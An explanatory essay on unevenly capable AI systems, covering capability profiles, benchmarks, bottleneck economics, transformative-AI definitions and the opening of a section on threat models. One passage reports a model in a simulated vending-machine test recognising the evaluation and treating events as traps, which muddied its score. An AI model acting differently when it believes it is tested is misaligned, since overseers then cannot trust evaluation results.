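# Measuring AI Systems That Surpass Humans on Some Abilities but Not All

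## What it means to surpass humans on some axes but not all

A partly superhuman AI system does better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The leading systems of 2026 are all of this kind. Most are large language models, which acquire grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world by learning to predict the next word of a text, and are then trained further on problems whose answers a computer can check. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet in early 2026 the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% of them right, compared with 90.1% for people. Both results appear in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

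Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, named this pattern "jagged intelligence" in 2024. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reports that he was contrasting AI with the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving skills are correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. One impressive ability in a person is therefore a fair guide to the others. But knowing that a machine won a gold medal in mathematics is little help in predicting whether it can read a clock. To judge whether such a system could remake an economy or do great harm, we need to know which of its abilities are high and which are low.

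People often describe AI systems coarsely, by how capable or how general they are. Musser (2026) distinguishes these two properties in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A more detailed description lists each ability separately.

### Profiles, baselines and dominance

A capability is something a system can do under suitable conditions. An axis is one ability, such as mathematics or persuasion, on which systems and people can be ranked. A capability profile is the list of a system's scores, one for each axis. To say whether a score is above or below human level, we also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test.

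Whether a model surpasses humans depends a good deal on which humans it is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the baseline is the 81.2% scored by expert validators, and the best models reached 93% in 2025. On MMMU, which mixes college-level questions with charts and diagrams, Stanford HAI compares models with the best human expert, who scored 88.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came within 0.4 points of that score in February 2026. The clock test uses ordinary readers. Stanford HAI charts many such results together as percentages of their human baselines, so 105% means 5% better than the baseline. GPQA is at about 115%. The chart is convenient, but its 100% line represents different groups of people on different tests.

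Dominance is the strictest sense in which a system can surpass humans. A system dominates a human group, or another system, if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. Suppose a human group scores 50 on each of three axes, which all run from 0 to 100.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 | Average with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
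| Humans | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System X | 99 | 80 | 20 | 77.5 | 47.8 |
| System Y | 70 | 60 | 55 | 64 | 59 |

Y dominates the humans, but X does not, because it scores 20 on the third axis and they score 50. Perfect scores on the other two axes would not change this. Neither system dominates the other, because X is far ahead on the first two axes and far behind on the third. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, meaning that some pairs have no ranking.

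A weighted average produces a single ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, X gets 49.5 + 24 + 4 = 77.5 and Y gets 35 + 18 + 11 = 64. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the order flips: X gets 47.8, which is below the humans, and Y gets 59. If the third axis has weight *w* and the other two split the rest equally, X averages 89.5 − 69.5*w* and Y averages 65 − 10*w*. X leads while *w* is under about 0.41 and scores below the human group when *w* is above about 0.57. The scores don't determine *w*. It depends on the purpose, and somebody hiring a mathematician will choose a different value from somebody hiring a nurse.

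Y beats the humans under any weights, since it is at least five points ahead on every axis. Dominance of this kind is useful because it doesn't require agreement on which axes matter most or how many points on one axis equal a point on another. But a system doesn't dominate if people are better on even one axis, however strong it is on the others. If the list of axes includes housework, for example, no AI system comes close to dominating ordinary adults, because robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI.

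### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A test records what a system did on one occasion. Its capability may be greater, and its propensity, or what it usually does, is distinct from both.

Watches in advertisements nearly always show 10:10, and image generators trained on such photographs tend to draw that time too. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 generators for pictures of three identical clocks. When the request named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models drew all three correctly in 34% of images when the times were given in digits, and in 30% when the request described in words where the hands should point. Adding a drawn reference dial raised the figure to 75%. The drawing may make the task easier, so the comparison is not perfectly fair, but a model that succeeds with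 it can evidently place the hands. Much of the failure on the plain request therefore seems to come from a learned tendency to draw 10:10 rather than an inability to draw other times.

The distinction is harder to draw for systems that act over long periods. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with 500 dollars. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 that relays Andon Labs' own post, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The model's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the test and recalled the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions, and it placed orders too small for wholesale prices. Its suspicion had some basis, since the rules do provide for dishonest and failing suppliers. The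 twelfth place might equally reflect weak commercial skill or how this model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

An AI system that succeeds at a task without cheating proves that it has the capability, while a failure shows only that the testers did not get it to perform. Specialists call the work of drawing out a system's best performance "elicitation".

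### Where the idea came from

By the 1980s, researchers had noticed that computers could do some things people find hard but struggled with things people find easy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks made similar remarks in the same decade, and the point became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking feel effortless because they evolved over many millions of years, whereas humans have had very little time to evolve an ability for algebra.

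Game programs later provided extreme examples of uneven ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players alive, in 2016. Each program excelled at one game and could do essentially nothing else, so its use was obvious without a theory of ability profiles.

Language models made the boundary much harder to see, because it now fell between tasks within the same ordinary job. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, released as a working paper in September 2023 and published in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with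 OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it. On 18 subtasks of product development and marketing, which the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced 40% higher-quality work than those without it (Business Data Solutions, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026).

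The researchers also designed a business case that the model was meant to get wrong, whose solution required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants solved it correctly. In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0% and 70.6% did, on average 19 points lower. The experiment measured people using a model, not the model alone, and its most lasting finding may be about the people. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that the boundary of the model's abilities was not obvious to highly skilled workers. GPT-4 is long out of date, and its failure on this task is not evidence of what current systems can do.

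### The unevenness in late 2026

Lists of AI weaknesses become outdated quickly. Metz wrote in April 2026 that the leading systems had failed to master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions that untrained people can solve. By September, ARC Prize was reporting in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions. Any example therefore needs a date and a check for later scores.

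AI models have quickly become better at reading clocks, but it remains a weakness. When ClockBench, a test with 180 clock designs, launched in 2025, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while people read 89.1% correctly, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% by March 2026, and the top score in September was 66.7%, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). Stanford HAI found that when people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, compared with about one to three hours for the models. A model's general quality also did not predict how well it read clocks. Claude Opus 4.6 read 8.9% of them correctly, although in March 2026 it led Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between anonymous answers.

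Results on office work at a computer are harder to interpret because the test changed. On the original OSWorld benchmark, accuracy rose in 2025 from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) then raised the average task length from under 30 agent steps to over 250, and most of its tasks involve several applications. It has 108 workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The failures that Yuan and colleagues analyse include losing track of constraints and of information gathered earlier.

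*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines two kinds of score for the longer test. Binary accuracy counts a task only if every part is right, while partial accuracy averages the credit for parts. A system that did three quarters of every workflow correctly would score 75% on partial accuracy and zero on binary accuracy, so the two kinds of score cannot be compared. The 66.3% on the original, much shorter tasks also does not show how well systems handle workflows of this length.

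Learning from practice is the weakness that changed most in 2026. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) describes a test called EBR-bench, in which models played the opening segment of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times and kept notes. Their scores stayed flat, far below that of an experienced player, who had reached 20 of the 21 objectives. The models tried few different decks and wasted resources. Players in the game take "fatigue", which uses up their cards and shortens the day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

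This changed in September, when GPT-6 Astra achieved perfect scores in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's author page *Benjamin Ou*. Epoch has since banned the card, although the best human player had used it too. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that frontier models perform above the median human on average and occasionally match the best. The human group consisted of only 15 people recruited from the creators' own networks, two of whom dropped out. There is now also direct evidence that models learn from repeated play. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models reached two or three more. These gains are modest, but in July they were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

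The remaining gaps are harder to express as a score. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and a co-author of the consultant experiment, tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November 2026 and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He calls Fable "Jagged AGI" because it almost meets that definition but still has gaps, which are no longer simple errors. The model worked out how to control a small USB keyboard without public instructions and wrote six games for it, all from a single request.

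When Mollick asked the model for original research, it produced a paper that found company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. He thought the design was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. It also did not properly preregister its hypotheses, although he had asked it to, and no human has fully checked the results.

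Mollick also had the model rebuild a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He and other AI systems found no major factual errors, but he found the first version joyless and the second childish, and the model wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. These are one expert's impressions, with no human baseline, and he wonders whether he was seeing bad taste, a different taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. The model fixed each fault in minutes once he pointed it out, but it had identified none of them unaided, so at least part of this gap may lie in what the model tends to do rather than what it can do.

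## Why transformative AI need not exceed humans at every task

An AI system with gaps like these could still change the world. Whether it does depends on the importance of the tasks it does well, and on whether people can handle the ones it does badly. It also depends on how large a change must be to count, which the term "transformative AI" is meant to specify.

### Definitions by effect and by skill

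Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This leaves a lot to judgment, so he also gave a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

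- AI systems can fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

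Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. The word "unaided" describes what the systems could do alone, and he noted that scientists working with them might make even faster progress. A system that needs people for part of the research would fail the condition about scientists, but it would meet the rough definition if it and the people working with it together caused a large enough transition.

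Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the definition of transformative AI requires. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. In his charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

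Other writers use "transformative" for smaller changes too. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) distinguish three levels of transformative change. At every level, the change is practically irreversible, meaning no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources of its time. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

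| Level | Kind of change | Historical analogue | Possible AI cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance, autonomous weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | Change extreme enough to alter the measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

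Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the radical level. Saying that AI will be as transformative as electricity is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it will meet his definition.

Definitions of AGI start from skills instead. Under OpenAI's Charter, AI counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at most work that has economic value. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. A 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* distinguishes AGI and superintelligence, which refer to what a system can do, from transformative AI, which refers to its effects on the world.

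A system can meet either kind of definition without meeting the other. It might match an educated adult on every cognitive ability but have little effect because it costs too much to run or the law forbids its use. It might also fall short of ordinary people in many areas and still speed up a few sciences enough to set off a transition.

### The argument in three premises

The case that a partly superhuman system could be transformative has three premises:

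1. What makes AI transformative is the size of its effects, whatever skills produce them.
2. Some effects of that size depend on a limited set of tasks, such as research and engineering.
3. People, other tools or reorganised work can supply what the system lacks.

If all three hold, an AI system could be transformative without dominating humans.

Premise 1 is true by definition, but it leaves open whether only a system better than people at everything could have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Premise 2 is meant to show that a less capable system could. Karnofsky argued that the agricultural and industrial revolutions seem to have come largely from the discovery and spread of new technologies and ideas. His examples of transformative AI include systems that analyse scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, and systems that accelerate a few important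 areas of science while remaining limited in other areas.

History only partly supports premise 2. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare and are useless for nearly everything else, but they belong to the narrowest level in the table. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that any technology has produced a radical transformation alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps in interaction with other social factors. They add that AI is a method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. Several uneven systems might therefore produce a radical transformation together, even if no single one could.

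Even if research is enough to start a transition, somebody still has to test the discoveries, build the factories and persuade people to buy the products. Premise 3 has to cover all of this work, and most of the disagreement is about whether it can. The objection is that some of this work will be a bottleneck task, which the system does badly or slowly and which the output of the whole process depends on.

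### Slow steps and unreliable steps

A formula from computer engineering gives the effect of a slow step. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, says how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the original working time goes *s* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and an AI system does 80 hours' worth of it 50 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 1.6, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 21.6 hours, which is 4.6 times faster. If the system can do 95 hours' worth, the project takes 5 + 1.9 = 6.9 hours, which is 14.5 times faster.

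| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if AI is 50 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 100 |

When an AI system can do 80% of the work, making it infinitely fast raises the overall speed-up only from 4.6 to 5. Instead extending the system to another 15% of the work more than triples the speed-up. Once AI is much faster than people, further speed adds little, and the overall gain depends mainly on how many of the remaining tasks it can take over.

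The law limits premise 3 but doesn't refute it. A field of science that moved 4.6 times faster would make ten years of progress in a little over two, which could be a large gain. The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but people may drop some of the slow ones or do them differently.

An unreliable step causes a different problem. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the labour economist David Autor's summary that if any one step in the chain fails, the entire production process fails. The economist Michael Kremer described this problem in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

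Suppose a process has ten steps, nine of which succeed 99% of the time and one 50%. If failures are independent, the whole process succeeds with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46%. Making the nine reliable steps perfect would raise this only to 50%, while giving the weak step to a person who gets it right 99% of the time would raise it to 90%. Under some ways of scoring AI systems, one weak skill similarly lowers the total score a great deal.

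The O-ring case shows why premise 3 matters so much and when it is easy to satisfy. One competent person at the weak step nearly doubles the success rate, and, as Autor points out, that person's work becomes more valuable as the other steps become more reliable. If the result is easy to check, repeated attempts may make even that person unnecessary. A step that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But attempts by the same AI system are often not independent. A model that cannot read a certain clock face may misread it five times in a row.

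### Weak links in a whole economy

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, applies this reasoning to entire economies in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and may well speed up economic growth, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. Each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors on a desktop computer than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. The working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), adds that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's summary of the article, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that Jones accepts rapid progress in AI but doubts that it will raise total growth by much in the medium term.

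Economists express the strength of weak links through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose that tasks with a combined weight of *p* become *s* times more productive and the rest stay the same. In the standard production function, output then rises by a factor of

Y = ((1 − p) + p × s^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is one half, this becomes Amdahl's formula, so making 80% of tasks 50 times as productive multiplies output by 4.6. When σ is 2, the same improvement multiplies output by about 34. However large *s* becomes, output has a ceiling if σ is below one but not if σ is above one. The bottleneck objection to premise 3 is in effect a claim that σ is low. In the slides for *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) define weak links this way, as σ < 1.

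In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) break down the past growth of key American sectors by task. They find that machine productivity at the task level has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. They argue that the main benefit of automation is that it moves more tasks to rapidly improving machines. The automated share of tasks therefore rises in their model too, and the dispute is about how fast. They assume that, on average, firms next automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They warn that the numbers in this draft may change.

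Critics have attacked the pace of growth in Jones's paper. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites its figures of 4% higher output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in the personal blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

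An economy growing 13% a year doubles in under six years. At 2%, the average US rate over a century and a half, doubling takes about 35 years. So even an economic model with weak links can produce growth that looks transformative if automation spreads quickly enough. The gap between 4% more output and 13% annual growth comes from assumptions about future machines that can't be settled with past data.

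*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, gives a theoretical reason to expect the share of automated tasks to keep rising. In their model, machines become more productive at a task as they get more data about it. When tasks complement one another, capital flows towards the tasks with little data because they limit overall output. Machine productivity at the next task to be automated therefore keeps pace with productivity at the tasks machines already do, and the economy becomes fully automated in the limit.

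This result is a good answer to the claim that weak links are permanent, but it holds only "in the limit", so they could still last a long time. It also depends on machine productivity growing without bound as data grows, which may not happen for tasks where useful data are scarce or a good result is hard to recognise.

### Reorganising the work

In Amdahl's formula and the O-ring example, AI does some of the steps but the process stays the same. Firms can also change the process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step manually, or use AI and check the output. AI can also do several consecutive steps, called a chain, with a person checking only the final result.

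Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might take over the three middle steps as one chain. The data scientist would then define the question, check the report and present it, without looking separately at the data or the analysis.

It can be worth giving AI a step that a person does better if AI can then do several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI succeeds at an analysis 80% of the time and at drafting the report 90% of the time. Checking any AI output takes a worker 10 minutes, and the worker asks again after each failure. A worker who does the analysis by hand in 5 minutes and has AI draft the report spends about 16 minutes on average. If AI does both steps and their failures are independent, it succeeds 72% of the time, and the worker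 spends about 14 minutes on average.

If we consider only the analysis, a person should do it, because it takes 5 minutes manually, while using AI would require 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes of checking on average. Doing the analysis manually and having AI draft the report takes 5 + 10/0.9 = 16.1 minutes. If AI does both steps in a chain, it succeeds 72% of the time and the checking takes 10/0.72 = 13.9 minutes. The chain is faster because a person has to step in at one fewer point.

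Demirer and colleagues also derive uneven gains from AI progress. A small improvement in AI may have almost no effect if it leaves the best arrangement of the work unchanged. Once reliability crosses a threshold, it becomes worthwhile to have AI do longer chains of steps, and many steps shift to AI at once. If so, slow gains so far are weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

The researchers tested the model on the task lists of American occupations and on business processes documented by practitioners. Steps done by AI appeared next to one another far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, those whose neighbours were done by AI were more likely to be done by AI too, and AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered. A language model supplied the order of the tasks in each occupation, and the researchers checked that order against sequences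 from other sources. The results fit the theory, but they describe how firms divide work today and don't measure any gain in output.

The savings also depend on whether errors in the hidden steps show up in the final output. A mistake in the choice of data may leave no trace in a well-written report. If so, the firm has sped up the process but brought back the O-ring problem without noticing.

### Knowing where the gaps are

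People can only make up for a system's weaknesses if they know where those weaknesses are. The consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on the business case lacked that knowledge. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this as an information problem. Users need to know how reliable the system is on the task at hand, but they usually see only its average quality.

He compares an AI system to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can answer correctly. Between the pylons it must guess, and longer spans are more dangerous. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who tolerates an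 average span of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure, but should refuse it because the average they experience is 6.8 metres.

The full model replaces the bridge with a line of possible tasks. The system knows the right answer at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task at *x*, between known points *a* and *b*, the uncertainty is

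σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

Here σ² is a variance, unrelated to the elasticity above. It is zero at the known points, largest midway between them, and averages one sixth of the length of the gap. Using the system is worth 1 − σ²/*q* to the user, compared with zero for not using it, where *q* is high if errors do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who cannot see the gaps should therefore use the system only if *q* is at least one sixth of the average length of the gaps that users encounter. If the known points are randomly scattered, that average is twice the average length of all gaps.

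Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The user still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones, so the relative unevenness is the same. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. But the average span the user experiences falls to 3.4 metres, and our cautious user can now cross without knowing where the pylons are. Scaling up an AI system can similarly make it useful even if its abilities remain uneven.

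The other remedy is to show users which tasks the system does reliably. They can then use it for those tasks and avoid the rest, and so get value from a system that would be too risky to use blindly. This is a small-scale example of premise 3, and it depends on good estimates of reliability for individual tasks. Without such estimates, people have to learn from experience, which Gans shows is slow when tasks vary in many ways. New AI models presumably make some of that learning obsolete. Gans chose his model's assumptions for mathematical convenience and did not fit them to data, so the model explains how the problem arises but cannot be used to estimate its size.

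### The case of AI research

AI research is the most important test of the argument because it is a limited set of tasks, many of which current systems do well, and any gain would feed into the next generation of systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. This figure, the company's R&D Automation Index, is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

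If that 26% were a share of working time, and that time fell to zero while everything else stayed the same, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times faster. The actual speed-up may be quite different, because the index doesn't measure time and Claude also helps with work that people lead. But a large jump in the share of work that AI leads can still mean a modest gain in speed as long as the share is far from 100%.

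As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic still sees itself on a path where people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. (Anthropic's own figure for the code is over 80%.) By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain is possible only if the work left to people, including setting direction and reviewing results, took less than 1% of the original working time. A thousandfold gain would need less than 0.1%.

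Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and their condition multiplies three quantities:

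(return to research effort) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

They put the return to research effort at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The gain in capability from better algorithms is about 6.5, so a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. For the product to exceed 1, the middle quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise effective research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

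The real figure is probably lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, each point of progress leads to little more than half a point of further progress, so the acceleration fades.

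Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster engineers do not supply. Both are reasons to think the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the researchers think the effect is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. They find that feedback loops are not yet strong enough, but leave open whether they soon will be.

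Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration early. In one version of the model, training an AI system needs two kinds of algorithm, and AI can improve only the second. If the total compute required is the sum of what each kind uses, overall efficiency *A* follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two kinds. Suppose both kinds initially use the same amount of compute and AI makes the second 50 times as efficient. Overall efficiency then rises by a factor of 1.96, as in the 50% row of the Amdahl table. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it stalls unless AI also begins to improve the first kind.

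They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, programming and mathematics, without getting much better at messier work. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that help with AI research, so it could run for some time while the rest of the economy changed little. Whether this led to a transformation would depend on whether the gains spread to other tasks. For instance, a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from few examples, which would help with almost everything.

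### Specialists or a broad floor

If a few strong abilities may be enough, developers might do better to stop aiming for generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, take this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that humans are not general either, and seem so only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly by a computer's standards.

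They argue for specialists on the grounds that resources are limited, so a system that devotes its capacity to one task should do better at it than one that spreads the same capacity over many. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best for every problem, and experiments in which training on several tasks made a model worse at each. Their main example is AlphaFold, which achieved large gains in predicting protein structures because its makers designed it for that purpose. They say a system that also had to fold laundry would probably predict protein structures less well.

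The theorem is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns all possible problems, and the problems people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure. They also count a general model that routes each question to a specialised part of itself as specialisation. On that reading, the success of today's general models is not evidence against their thesis, but the thesis also rules out much less.

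Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a proposed replacement for AGI, describes a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It would be measured by how fast a system acquires new skills. The system would not have to be good at everything already, but it would have to be able to learn to surpass people at any human task, so AlphaFold would not qualify. The case for specialists therefore supports the claim that narrow systems can be extremely useful, but the goal proposed for the field is very broad.

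Hassabis objected that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. In their view, human brains are extremely general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, but we can't infer from either how general an AI system must be to transform an economy.

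Jones takes the opposing view, arguing from the economics of weak links that growth will accelerate only once automation has removed the vast majority of them, which delays the large gains. AI would then first need to be competent at a broad range of tasks, and exceptional ability at a few would achieve little until it was. This argument is convincing for growth across a whole economy, much of which consists of physical work and care that robots still do poorly. It is less convincing for Karnofsky's other routes, in which one discovery or one surveillance technology drives the change, because those involve far fewer links.

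The weak-link argument also applies much more to building things than to breaking them. Jones points out that weak links may speed up the risks even as they slow the benefits, since damage to a single link can do great harm. His example is a bad actor using an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such a system could be dangerous long before tests of its weakest abilities showed any sign of it.

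## Which abilities matter for catastrophic risk

A threat model describes how a particular harm could happen, including the steps involved and the abilities each step requires. To judge an AI system against a threat model, we need only its scores on those abilities. For example, we can ignore a system's score on reading clocks when judging whether it could break into a bank's network, because the break-in doesn't require that skill.

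Suppose a route to some harm requires a level *tᵢ* on each axis *i* that it uses, and the system scores *xᵢ*. The system can complete the route alone only if

xᵢ ≥ tᵢ on every axis the route uses.

This condition does not depend on average intelligence. In the first section's invented example, system X scores 99, 80 and 20, and system Y scores 70, 60 and 55. X can complete a route that requires 90 on the first axis, 70 on the second and nothing on the third, but Y cannot. Y still has the higher average if the third axis gets most of the weight, so a regulator who relied on that average would worry about Y instead of X.

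Nobody knows exactly what levels of ability an AI system would need to cause a catastrophe. Much of the work on catastrophic risk is about which abilities matter and how high they must be.

### Carlsmith's "advanced capability"

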